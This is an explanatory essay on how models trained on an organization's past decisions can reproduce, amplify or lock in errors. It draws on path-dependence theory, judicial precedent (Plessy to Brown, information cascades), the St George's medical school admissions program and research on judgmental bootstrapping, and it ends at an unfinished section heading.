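# Training AI models on an organization's own past decisions and the risk of institutional lock-in

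## How a model learns from an organization's records, and what lock-in means

Banks, public agencies, employers and customer service departments decide many similar cases, and most keep records of their decisions. Many now use those records to build AI systems that decide new cases or suggest decisions to staff. This saves labor and can make decisions more uniform. But if an organization handled some past cases badly, the system may repeat those mistakes, and the organization may find them harder to notice or stop than when people decided every case.

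A bank's file on a loan application is a typical record. It holds facts about the applicant (income, occupation, debts), the decision, the date and perhaps a line giving the reason. If the bank made the loan, the file later shows whether the borrower repaid. It leaves out much else, such as the impression the applicant made in an interview. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, a review of research on how organizations draw on experience, observe that a good deal of experience goes unrecorded because recording costs too much. They add that an organization's routines preserve the lessons of its history without the history itself. A new loan officer, or a model trained on the files, may learn that the bank turns down self-employed applicants without learning that the practice began after one bad year.

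### Three routes from the records into a system

The first route is training, which adjusts a model's weights, the many numbers it uses to turn an input (the facts of a case) into an output (a decision or a piece of text). A program gives the model a past case, compares its output with the answer on file, and changes the weights slightly to bring the output closer to that answer. The program repeats this for thousands or millions of cases. An organization can train a small model from scratch, or it can take an existing model, such as a language model already trained on a vast amount of general text, and train it further on its own records, which developers call fine-tuning. Afterwards, the influence of any one record is spread across the weights, so nobody can simply find it and delete it.

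Retrieval supplies the model with past records without changing its weights. The organization keeps its records in a searchable store. When a new case arrives, software finds the most similar old cases and puts them in the model's input along with the new one. If staff correct or remove a record, the system uses the updated store for the next decision.

The oldest way to learn from an organization's records is to compute a score from past statistics. A bank's analyst might calculate what share of past borrowers in each occupation failed to repay, convert the shares into points, and set a total above which the bank lends. Anyone can read the table of points, but its numbers don't change until someone recalculates them.

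The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* sorts automated systems by where their rules come from. Some software applies rules that people wrote by hand and needs no past decisions. Some copies the informal judgments that people made in the past. A third kind finds its own rules by predicting an outcome, as when a lender looks for patterns in repayment histories. The second and third kinds may use the same files, but they differ in which column the developer treats as the right answer.

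### Decision labels and outcome labels

Developers call that right answer the label. The loan files contain both decision labels ("approved" or "refused"), which record what the bank did, and outcome labels ("repaid" or "defaulted"), which record what happened afterwards. Baumann's (2025) doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, writes Y for the outcome, Ŷ for the model's prediction of it, and D for the decision. In the simplest case, the decision is to approve whenever Ŷ exceeds a fixed threshold. A developer who trains on decision labels uses past values of D in place of Y.

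Suppose that loan officers decided 1,000 applications, wrongly refused 100 self-employed people who would have repaid, and got the other 900 right. A model that copies every decision scores 100% when tested against these records. A better model, which approves those 100 people and matches the officers everywhere else, scores 90%. Each corrected mistake counts as an error, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring model picks the one that repeats all 100 mistakes. Adding more records of the same kind does not fix this problem.

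A model trained on past decisions can remove random errors while preserving consistent ones. If tired officers refused one in ten of a set of applicants who looked alike on paper, a model that outputs the most likely decision approves all of them. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) studies consistent errors by examining what a standard machine-learning model inherits from the people who evaluated micro-loan applications. It separates bias that comes from an evaluator's preferences from bias that comes from mistaken beliefs about risk, although the decision is labeled "refused" in either case.

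Outcome labels avoid this problem but are incomplete, because the bank learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, worked out a surprising effect of it in police searches, which they call bias reversal. In their model, an officer searches a pedestrian when the estimated chance of finding contraband is at least c, the burden of a search relative to the value of a find. An officer with a bias of size τ against Black pedestrians searches them at the lower threshold of c − τ. If c is 30% and τ is 20 points, the officer searches white pedestrians when the chance is at least 30% and Black pedestrians when it is at least 10%. Searches of Black pedestrians then turn up contraband less often, so a model trained on the search results rates them as less risky than it would have if the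 officers had been unbiased.

Lending works the same way, except that the bias raises the bar. An officer biased against a group approves only its most impressive members, those members repay unusually well, and the model learns to favor the group. This result assumes that officers act on something they saw but did not record, that their bias comes from taste rather than stereotype, and that the outcome is measured honestly. It also requires some approvals, since a group that the bank always refused leaves no repayments to learn from. The choice of label matters too. Rambachan and Roth prove the more familiar result, that the model inherits the bias, for cases where the developer trains it on the human decision instead of on repayment. The model can also inherit the bias if the developer fills in missing outcomes by assuming the worst, for example by entering every refused applicant as a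 defaulter.

### Reproduction, amplification and lock-in

People who worry about systems of this kind often run three different complaints together. Reproduction means that a model repeats an error at about the rate at which it occurs in the records. Amplification means that an error grows from one round of training or use to the next. Lock-in means that an organization's past practice persists because its own system makes errors hard to notice or a decided change hard to carry out. Any of them can occur without the others:

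- Reproduction alone: a bank's officers wrongly refused 10% of sound applicants, and so does the model that learned from them. The rate stays at 10%, a monthly audit catches it, and the bank replaces the model within a week.
- Amplification alone: a support desk retrains its reply model every month on the replies it sent the month before. The share that promise a delivery date the firm cannot meet goes from 1% to 2% to 4%. Customers complain at once, and the desk goes back to the original model the same afternoon.
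- Lock-in alone: a shop's clerks correctly applied a 30-day limit on returns, and a model learned it from them. The shop then extends the limit to 60 days, but the model is so entangled with other software that it goes on refusing returns at day 31 for most of a year. The records held no error to reproduce, and nothing grew.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a case of reproduction at a British medical school in the 1980s. A program trained on old admission files carried over the selectors' discrimination without adding any. The purest case of amplification is a model trained repeatedly on model output, which first loses rare cases and later becomes less accurate.

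The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest, because one round of training can push an error above its rate in the data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes this argument about models that predict rearrest. Arrest is a biased measure of crime, and a model built to predict it as accurately as possible treats traits that correlate with being Black as signs of risk. The paper extends this claim to every model that maximizes accuracy on a biased target, which looks too strong. Suppose officers wrongly refused six in ten sound applicants whose files looked alike. A model that outputs the most likely decision would refuse all ten. If the officers had refused four in ten, the model would refuse none. A single increase in the error rate becomes amplification only if the rate rises again when the next model learns from the first one's decisions.

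Two tests identify lock-in. The first is whether the organization can notice the error, which requires an independent signal, meaning evidence about the right answer that the system's own outputs did not produce. A bank finds out about a wrong approval when the borrower defaults, but a wrong refusal does not appear in its books because the applicant goes elsewhere. The bank can therefore watch its losses closely for years and never see the 100 self-employed people it should have accepted. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes a general version of this problem. Organizations settle into the activities they are good at, meet fewer and fewer failures there, and end up with a record that overstates how well they would do elsewhere. An organization's structure can also hide errors, as when front-line staff handle customers' complaints without passing them on.

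Automation may remove an accidental safeguard against lock-in. Levitt and March point out that people retrieve an organization's past practice unreliably, and that their lapses are in effect small unplanned experiments. A clerk who forgets that the bank refuses self-employed applicants, and approves one, gives the bank a repayment history it would otherwise lack. Levitt and March expected the expert systems of the 1980s, which retrieved routines without such lapses, to make it harder for organizations to learn. They did not measure this effect, but their argument applies at least as strongly to a model that handles every case the same way.

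The other test measures the time between when someone with authority adopts a new practice and when new cases are decided differently. That time should be compared with how long the same organization took to change before it had the system, since retraining a few hundred clerks takes time too. A delay caused by a statute or a labor contract is a real obstacle, but it does not count as lock-in, which includes only obstacles that the system itself creates.

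### Path dependence and the competency trap

The term lock-in comes from economics, where it is part of the larger idea of path dependence. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of changes path-dependent when remote events, including accidents, can have an important influence on its outcome. His example is the QWERTY keyboard, developed in the 1870s partly to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 such machines, and newer designs soon removed the jamming problem. But touch typing, which arrived late in that decade, was built around QWERTY. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had it, which gave offices more reason to buy it, and by the mid-1890s the industry had locked in to that layout. David names three conditions for lock-in: parts that have to fit together (here the keys and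 the typist's memory), costs that fall as more people use one system, and investments that are hard to undo.

Economists explain such cases by increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Chance puts one side ahead, everyone then adopts it, and persuading a few drivers to switch has no lasting effect. The winning side need not be the better one. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applies the idea to institutions and defines path dependence narrowly. Each step along a path must make the next step along it more likely, so that leaving becomes harder; it is not enough that history matters. Following Arthur, Pierson lists four sources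 of increasing returns: high set-up costs, skill gained through use, the benefit of doing what others do, and expectations about which option will win. An AI system that has cost a great deal to build, that staff have learned to work with, and on which other software depends has at least the first three.

Pierson uses the example of an urn containing one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats until the urn is full. The final mix could be almost anything, but in any one urn it depends largely on the early draws, and later draws barely change it. A system that decides each new case by copying a randomly chosen old one, then adds the result to its records, would behave the same way. Averaged over many such urns, the share of red stays at one half, so this kind of lock-in can happen without an error growing on average.

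Critics dispute the theory's standard example, the QWERTY keyboard. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the debate, reports that the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found the evidence for a much faster rival keyboard dubious and put the rival's advantage at 6% at most. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY was an efficient design for its setting. Neither point refutes David's account of how the layout spread, which, Puffert notes, Liebowitz and Margolis did not address. Their more general objection, which matters more for organizations, is that if a better option exists, someone who can foresee the gain has a reason to pay for the switch. No single typist or office could change the standard keyboard, but a bank can order a change to its own lending system and keep the profit. If a bank still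 keeps a bad practice, the more likely explanations are that it cannot see the error or that its system is slow to change. The objection is weaker for public bodies, since Pierson finds that politics has less competition to punish mistakes, shorter time horizons, and rules that favor the status quo.

A single organization can get stuck in what organization theory calls a competency trap. Levitt and March define this as occurring when an organization does well enough with an inferior procedure that it keeps using it, and so never gains enough experience with a better one to make it worth using. In a payoff table that Puffert reproduces from Arthur's later work, procedure A yields 10 at first and gains 1 for every ten uses, while procedure B yields only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten uses. B catches up after thirty uses, and after ninety it yields 31 to A's 19. Anyone who picks the higher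 payoff each time starts with A and never switches. Levinthal and March cite Ford, which became so good at building the Model T that it had to close the plant for a considerable time to move to the Model A. An AI model tuned for years on one way of deciding can put its owner in the same position, because any new approach looks worse at first.

### Why consistency with the past has value

Still, sticking to past practice is not a fault in itself. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives two reasons why people object to inconsistent decisions. The first is that two applicants who are alike in every relevant respect deserve the same answer, whichever officer handles their case. The second is that people need to know roughly how a bank or an agency will treat them to plan their lives. Courts apply the same preference for consistency when they follow precedent, treating a past ruling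 as a reason to decide a similar case the same way.

Past decisions also preserve experience that would otherwise be lost when staff leave. Levitt and March point to studies of aircraft factories in the 1930s and 1940s, where the labor cost of an airframe fell as the total number built rose. They also warn against changing practices too often, because an organization that changes a practice before seeing enough results cannot tell whether it worked and is likely to drift at random instead of improving.

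However, applying a rule consistently does not mean there is a good reason for it. The same chapter imagines a coach who always picks the track team by the color of the runners' sneakers. Every runner can predict the result, and runners in the same color get the same treatment, but the choice is still arbitrary because it does nothing to produce a faster team. Organizations have long been able to depart from a practice without abandoning it by declaring a decision an exception that sets no precedent. Levitt and March write that this makes routines flexible in the short term and stable in the long term. It can carry over to an AI system only if the records mark which decisions were exceptions, because a model that receives just the facts and the decision cannot tell an exception from the rule.

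## How courts follow and overturn their own past rulings

Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and Britain have deliberately followed their past rulings for centuries, but they also have recognized ways to abandon a ruling. Their record provides a baseline for how hard it is to correct an old mistake when people make every decision and write down their reasons.

### Binding precedent and the ways out of it

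Stare decisis, Latin for standing by what has been decided, is the rule that courts should follow precedent. Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay that compares judges with AI models, that a lower court must follow the courts above it and that a court also gives weight to its own earlier decisions. Precedent therefore sometimes requires judges to reach a result they think is wrong.

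A court's duty to follow its own past rulings is weaker than its duty to follow those of a higher court. When the US Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the majority described following precedent as a norm but "not an inexorable command." The three dissenting justices replied that the majority had abandoned a principle central to the rule of law.

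Judges have two main ways to change a precedent, distinguishing and overruling, which Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) define in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*. A court that distinguishes a case accepts the precedent but limits its scope, and writes a new rule for cases the precedent no longer covers. A court that overrules replaces the precedent. Suppose a court has held that owners must pay when an aggressive dog bites someone, and the next victim is a burglar. The court could distinguish the case by exempting owners whose dogs bite intruders. Or it could overrule the precedent and hold that owners must pay only if they were careless. Any court can distinguish a case, but a precedent can be overruled only by the court that set it or a higher one.

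Other people can start a change too. A losing party can appeal, which gives a higher court a chance to correct a ruling before other judges rely on it. An outvoted judge can publish a dissent, which doesn't affect the case but gives others an argument to use later. And a legislature can rewrite a statute if it dislikes how the courts read it. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a worker had to complain within 180 days of the decision that set her unequal pay. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented and called on Congress to act, and in 2009 Congress changed the law so that each unequal paycheck starts a new period for complaining. Legislation can't undo a ruling about the US Constitution, because that takes a constitutional amendment or a new decision by the Court.

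### From *Plessy* to *Brown*

The best-known overruling in American law came 58 years after the original decision. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway cars for Black and white passengers. Under the doctrine of "separate but equal," a state could exclude people from public facilities by race as long as it provided separate ones. Only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. Lower courts had to follow the ruling, and states relied on it to run segregated school systems.

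Civil rights lawyers spent years bringing cases that accepted the "separate but equal" doctrine and attacked the way states applied it. In *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), the Court ordered the University of Texas to admit a Black applicant to its law school because the separate school Texas had set up was not equal, but it declined to reconsider *Plessy*. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), families from several states argued that segregated schools were unconstitutional even if the buildings and teachers were equally good. The Court agreed unanimously, and over the next few years it applied the same principle to buses, parks and beaches. But school boards and state governments resisted, and ten years after *Brown* most Black children in the South still attended segregated schools.

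Harlan set out what was wrong with *Plessy* in his dissent on the day of the ruling. The error stood until 1954 because correcting it also required a court with both the authority and the will to overrule. A system can therefore pass the first test of lock-in, whether anyone can notice the error, and still keep the error for decades.

### How a wrong precedent can sustain itself

*Plessy* lasted partly because many judges and voters wanted segregation. But a wrong precedent can also last when every judge wants the right answer, as the economic theory of information cascades explains. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a cascade as a situation in which people do best to act the same way regardless of their own information. The theory treats each past decision as evidence and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising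 a probability, to calculate how much that evidence is worth. Legal scholars have begun to use Bayes' rule too, and *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (Capps, 2026) builds a general account of precedent on it.

Suppose a legal question has one right answer, yes or no, and the two are equally likely at the start. Judges rule on the question one after another. Each forms a private reading of the law, which is right with probability 0.7, and can see the earlier rulings but not the readings behind them. The first judge follows their own reading. If the second judge's reading disagrees with the first ruling, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume the second judge also follows their own reading. The first two rulings therefore reveal two independent readings.

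Now suppose the first two judges ruled yes, and the third reads the law as no. If yes is right, the chance of this pattern is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.147. If no is right, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.063. The probability that the precedent is right is therefore 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063), or 0.7, so the third judge should rule yes, against their own reading. The fourth judge knows that the third would have ruled yes either way, so the fourth learns nothing from that ruling and faces the same problem, as does every later judge.

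The first two rulings are both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both right 49% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they conflict and cancel out, and the third judge starts afresh. Including these later starts, the courts eventually settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. The figure rises to about 25% if judges who face balanced evidence toss a coin, as Bikhchandani and colleagues normally assume. If 101 judges each ruled on their own reading instead, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. In a cascade, a hundred matching precedents contain only about two judges' worth of evidence, even though they look overwhelming.

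In *Stampede to Judgment*, Daughety and Reinganum (1999) apply this reasoning to appeals courts. U.S. regional appeals courts, called circuits, read one another's decisions but are not bound by them. In the model, each court has some private information about how the supreme court would interpret the law, but later courts rely less and less on that information and more on earlier rulings. In the paper's example, six circuits found a law's basic provision constitutional before the Supreme Court struck it down. This fits the model but doesn't prove that the courts copied one another, because judges with similar training may make the same mistake independently.

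In theory, a cascade should be easy to break because everyone in it knows that the consensus rests on little evidence. One new piece of public evidence, as good as a single judge's reading, can be enough to make later judges think for themselves. But Daughety and Reinganum point out that the higher court rarely reviews rulings on which the lower courts agree, so the most complete consensus gets the least scrutiny.

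Judges publish their reasons as well as their decisions, which is a serious problem for the simple cascade model. Eric Talley, a law professor, argued in 1999 that cascades among courts require highly restrictive conditions, partly because written opinions can pass on detailed information. If later judges could see every earlier judge's private reading of the law, they would eventually reach the right answer. They can also give little weight to an opinion that openly defers to other circuits. How much this helps depends on how carefully they read. A judge with a heavy caseload may notice that six courts agree and not check whether five of them merely cited the first. Partial disclosure doesn't rule out a wrong cascade, which can form and last forever even if each judge also learns the previous judge's private reading.

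Some courts guard against the problem by having junior judges vote first. According to the Talmud, judges on the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges would not hear their senior colleagues' views before giving their own. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that some courts in the US Navy still vote in a similar order.

### Gradual change and sudden reversal

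A cascade is one of several ways a legal system can become tied to its early decisions. Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* distinguishes three. First, each decision makes the next more likely to take a particular form, a process of increasing returns that Pierson described in politics. Second, law evolves in bursts, but each burst builds on existing doctrine. Third, the order in which courts consider competing options can affect which one wins. The cascade model gives a simple example of this third effect. If two judges who read the law as yes come before two who read it as no, every later judge rules yes, and if the order is reversed, every later judge rules no.

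Precedent can also make judges less likely to notice that the world has changed. Hathaway's *The Path Dependence of the Law* argues that a judge who sees nothing new in a case can cite the old ruling without defending it, and so has less reason to ask whether it still makes sense. The paper concludes that, other things being equal, courts should consider relaxing stare decisis where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful.

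However, overruling more often also has drawbacks. Gennaioli and Shleifer model a court that decides when the owner of an unleashed dog must pay for a bite. The court sets a threshold of aggressiveness between 0 (very peaceful) and 1 (very aggressive), and owners of dogs above it pay. Some judges favor owners and want a high threshold, some favor victims and want a low one, and the rest want whatever is best for society. Overruling means extra work and a risk of criticism for the judge, which the model represents as a personal penalty, k. A judge overrules only if the square of the gap between the old threshold and the one the judge prefers is at least 2k.

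Suppose that k, the effort of overruling, is 0.05, that the best threshold is 0.5, and that one camp of biased judges wants 0.7 and the other wants 0.3. The camps are 0.4 apart, and the square of that gap, 0.16, exceeds the 0.1 needed to justify the effort, so they overrule each other whenever they get the chance. An unbiased judge is only 0.2 away from either rule, and the square of that gap, 0.04, is too small, so this judge leaves the bad rule alone. Unless an unbiased judge happened to set the first rule, the law swings between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. If k were high enough, the first rule would stay in place, good or bad. Litigation does not reliably fix this, because people also challenge good rules when they expect a sympathetic judge.

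Distinguishing works better in a companion model, Gennaioli and Shleifer's *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), where judges who pursue their own agendas still improve the law on average when they change it this way. A judge who wants to help dog owners has to name a relevant fact that the old rule ignored, such as the dog being behind a fence. The judge may choose that fact out of bias, but the law becomes more precise, and over many cases the biases tend to cancel out. A bank does something similar when it keeps its rule against lending to self-employed applicants but exempts those with two years of audited accounts.

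In the cascade model, judges share a goal but are unsure of the answer, so they may defer too much, whereas in the overruling model they want different outcomes and may reverse one another too often. The limited evidence available suggests that courts do not reliably settle on stable rules. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer followed 465 state appellate decisions from 1970 to 2005 on whether the economic loss rule, which limits lawsuits over purely financial harm, applied to construction disputes. The law did not converge on a stable rule, and it evolved differently in different states.

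### Two centuries of American rulings

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Common Law Ages*, looked for breaks with precedent on a much larger scale, in 3,976,542 US judicial opinions from 1800 to 2000. They used citations instead of reading the opinions. For each ruling, they counted later cases that cite it but none of the precedents it relied on (nᵢ), later cases that cite both (nⱼ), and later cases that cite only those older precedents (nₖ). The disruption index is

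D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ).

The score, D, runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later judges treated the ruling as a new starting point. If 50 later cases cite only the ruling, 20 cite both the ruling and its precedents, and 30 cite only the precedents, D is 0.3. *Brown* scores 0.33 and *Plessy* 0.03.

Most of that tenfold gap comes from nₖ, the number of cases that cite a ruling's precedents but not the ruling itself. The published figures imply that such cases make up about nine in ten of those counted for *Plessy*, compared with about four in ten for *Brown*. The two rulings differ only fairly modestly among the cases that do cite them: 34% of those citing *Plessy* also cite its precedents, against 22% for *Brown*. Without nₖ, *Plessy* would score 0.32 and *Brown* 0.56. Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis with a version of the index that leaves out nₖ, and the long-term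 trend remained.

The average score fell sharply during the 19th century and then began to level off, reaching about 0.1 by the time of *Brown*. Part of the early fall may be due to the legal system's youth, since a judge in 1810 had few American precedents to cite. The Supreme Court also now hears more cases in areas such as criminal procedure, where rulings tend to be less disruptive.

Lee and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the volume of case law. The number of published cases grew roughly as the population raised to the power 1.74, so when the population doubled, the number of cases more than tripled. Over the full two centuries, courts with more accumulated cases issued less disruptive rulings. But this relationship disappears in the analysis of 1937 to 2000, which also accounts for the justices' political views. In that period, rulings were less disruptive in years when the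 justices were more ideologically divided. The study shows only correlations, so it remains plausible but unproven that a growing body of precedent makes courts rigid.

Supreme Court decisions are on average more than three times as disruptive as those of the lower federal courts, as one would expect if lower courts must follow precedent and only the top court can overrule it. Outside pressure also seems to matter. Disruption in the federal courts rose briefly around the 1870s, when the country was rebuilding after the Civil War and courts faced new questions about the rights of people freed from slavery. In *Strauder v. West Virginia* (1880), which scores 0.36, the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept Black men off juries. The scores don't measure whether a ruling was right. A terrible decision would score highly if later cases cited it without the earlier cases it relied on.

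### What each way out requires

To distinguish a precedent, a judge needs to know the earlier court's reasons, because they show which facts mattered. A published opinion gives those reasons, and a dissent records the case against them. If only outcomes were recorded, a later judge would have to guess at the reasons, as in the cascade model.

Overruling also requires authority. A trial judge may see what is wrong with a Supreme Court precedent and still have to apply it. Even a court with the power to overrule has to consider what else depends on the rule. *Path Dependence and Legal Development* calls this embeddedness, and argues that the more parts of the law rely on an approach, the less scope there is to change it.

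Courts also have to wait for someone to bring a case. An appeal needs a losing party who thinks the higher court is likely to reverse the decision, as *Careerist Judges* assumes in its model of how judges behave. People who can't afford a lawyer or expect to lose often never go to court, and a settled precedent gives them good reason to expect to lose. Legislatures can change the law without a litigant, but only if a majority cares enough to do so. A loan applicant who is refused without reasons and has nowhere to appeal cannot start either process.

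## St George's medical school: a program built to copy a selection panel

In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to take over part of the school's admissions work. He was also one of the assessors who read application forms and chose whom to interview. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, puts the number of applicants at about 12 for each of 150 places. The school interviewed roughly a quarter of them and offered places to about 70% of those it interviewed, so most rejections happened before the interview.

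Franglen wanted to save the assessors' time and remove inconsistencies in their grading. He studied how he and his colleagues made their choices, wrote rules to match, and adjusted them until the results were close to their own. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that in 1979 both the program and the assessors graded that year's applicants. The program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

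The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The program gave women and people from ethnic minorities worse scores, whatever their academic record. Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer who helped expose the program, wrote in a later blog post that he asked its operator to enter one applicant first as male and Caucasian, then as female and non-Caucasian. The score went from 19, which meant an interview, to 37, which meant rejection. IEEE Spectrum describes the penalties as points taken off, whereas in Collier's account a high score was bad. But the magazine's penalties, 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for being a woman, add up to the same 18-point gap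 that Collier saw.

### Why this was reproduction

Franglen wrote the rules by hand, but the panel's gradings served as his decision labels. The 1979 test therefore had the same flaw as scoring a lending model against the bank's old decisions, because the program scored well by copying the panel's decisions, including the mistaken ones.

Suppose the panel and the program wrongly refused interviews to the same 60 people, and a fair program would have interviewed them instead of 60 others. If the fair program matched the panel on everyone else, it would have disagreed with it about 120 of 2,000 applicants, for an agreement rate of 94%. IEEE Spectrum takes the 1979 result to mean that Franglen's program agreed with the panel 90 to 95% of the time. On that reading, a fair program and a discriminatory one could have had the same agreement rate.

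Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reproduced bias already in the system and added none. They are probably right, but the published correlation doesn't prove it, because a program can match a panel closely overall and still rate a small group somewhat lower or higher than the panel would.

There is no evidence of a feedback loop. Franglen tuned the program to human gradings, and none of these accounts describes him later retuning it on its own selections. When Collier confronted him in 1986, Franglen replied, by Collier's account, "It used to be worse." He may have meant the program or the panel, but neither reading suggests the bias was growing.

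About 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. These figures come from a survey by Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke of students who took their final examinations at 11 London schools between 1982 and 1984. The comparison seems to favor the school, but it reflects the panel's decisions rather than the program's effect. A medical degree takes about five years, so nearly all of these students must have entered by 1979, when people still made the selections.

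These figures also don't show that the panel was fair, because nobody knew what share of applicants came from minorities. A school where 25% of applicants and 12% of students have non-European names may discriminate more than one where both figures are 5%. Lowry and Macpherson found the comparison "more worrying than reassuring," because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing.

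### What automation added

When people did the grading, an assessor impressed by an applicant could mark the form generously, whatever colleagues tended to do. Suppose half the assessors took 30 points off for a non-European name and the other half took off nothing. A program fitted to their average would take 15 points off every applicant with such a name, including those who would have had a fair assessor. Depending on the cutoff, this could lead to more or fewer refusals, but it would remove the disagreement between assessors that might have alerted someone to the problem.

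After 1982, no assessor had to look at the forms of people the program had rejected. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school, criticized staff because many did not know what the program contained and those who did failed to report the bias. IEEE Spectrum reports that many staff regarded the program as beyond question.

Several people at the school had a chance to stop the program. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, the junior administrator who ran the program, warned that it discriminated, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Staff who reviewed the program noticed that it gave weight to names and places of birth, but Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. But coming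 from the school's own records did not make the rules fair. Collier wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school selected students, and got one reply, which did not address his concerns. The dean told him in a corridor that he, Collier, would not understand the program.

This is at most a partial case of lock-in. The program made the discrimination harder for most staff to notice. But Evans noticed it, and it continued for two more years because his superiors chose to do nothing, much as *Plessy* remained law long after Harlan's dissent. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software would have been hard to change. The penalties were explicit rules that Franglen could have deleted.

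### The case for copying experts

Research supported Franglen's hope of removing inconsistency. Psychologists had been studying a method called judgmental bootstrapping, in which a researcher builds a simple formula to predict an expert's judgments and then uses it in place of the expert. Although the formula is based on the expert's judgments rather than the correct answers, it is often more accurate than the expert.

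Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with formulas built to copy their judgments. Each psychologist saw 11 personality test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to each psychologist's ratings. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the formulas' ratings had 0.31. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it copied in 86% of comparisons. When Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate in 72% of comparisons.

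The gain is small, but an equation that Goldberg adapted from earlier work shows where it comes from. The accuracy of a judge is

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

Here Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the test scores predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well the judge's own formula predicts the judge's decisions. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, so it is high when the judge weighs the evidence roughly as the best formula does. C measures any real insight that a weighted sum misses. When the formula replaces the judge, it predicts its own output perfectly, so Rₛ becomes 1, the second term disappears, and the formula's accuracy is G × Rₑ.

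For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46 and Rₛ was 0.77. Perfect consistency raised the first term from about 0.24 to 0.31, a gain of 0.07. Dropping the second term removed about 0.05, because the psychologists had a little insight that the formula could not capture. The net gain was about 0.03.

G is the same for the judge and the formula. If the judge gives weight to something irrelevant, such as a surname, the formula does too. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model will inherit any misconceptions that the judges share. The formula therefore removes the judges' random errors but keeps the errors they share, as does a model trained on loan officers' decisions.

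Averaging the ratings of several judges also reduces random error, but like fitting a formula, it does not correct a mistake that all the judges make. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the correlation rose to 0.35. A formula fitted to the average did not improve on this, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the random error.

The study closest to Franglen's problem looked at graduate school admissions. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes this study, which Dawes had published in 1971, of 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 with faculty's later ratings of the students, while a formula built to imitate the committee's ratings correlated 0.25. The committee's figure is based on just 23 students because its rating scale had changed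 from year to year. The study also has the selective labels problem, since all 111 students had been admitted.

Dawes also tried formulas that did not use the committee's weights. Adding up test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college, weighting them equally, gave a correlation of 0.48. Random weights averaged 0.39, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. Across five such studies, random weights did about as well as weights copied from judges. Much of the benefit of bootstrapping therefore seems to come from using any sensible formula consistently, rather than from preserving the experts' wisdom.

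Later evidence also suggests the gain is modest. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and found that the formulas did better than the judges in 42 of the tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07. For experts it was only 0.03, and the margin of error included zero.

These studies support replacing inconsistent judgment with a formula, but they offer little support for copying the panel's decisions, as St George's did. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts matter and bad at combining them. The school could have asked its staff to choose the relevant facts and then weighted those facts equally. Someone would then have had to propose a non-European name as a reason for rejection, instead of finding that pattern in the panel's records. The school also had no evidence that the program picked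 better students than the panel did, because Franglen compared the program's scores with the panel's grades and not with how well students later did.

### Whether the program made discrimination easier to prove

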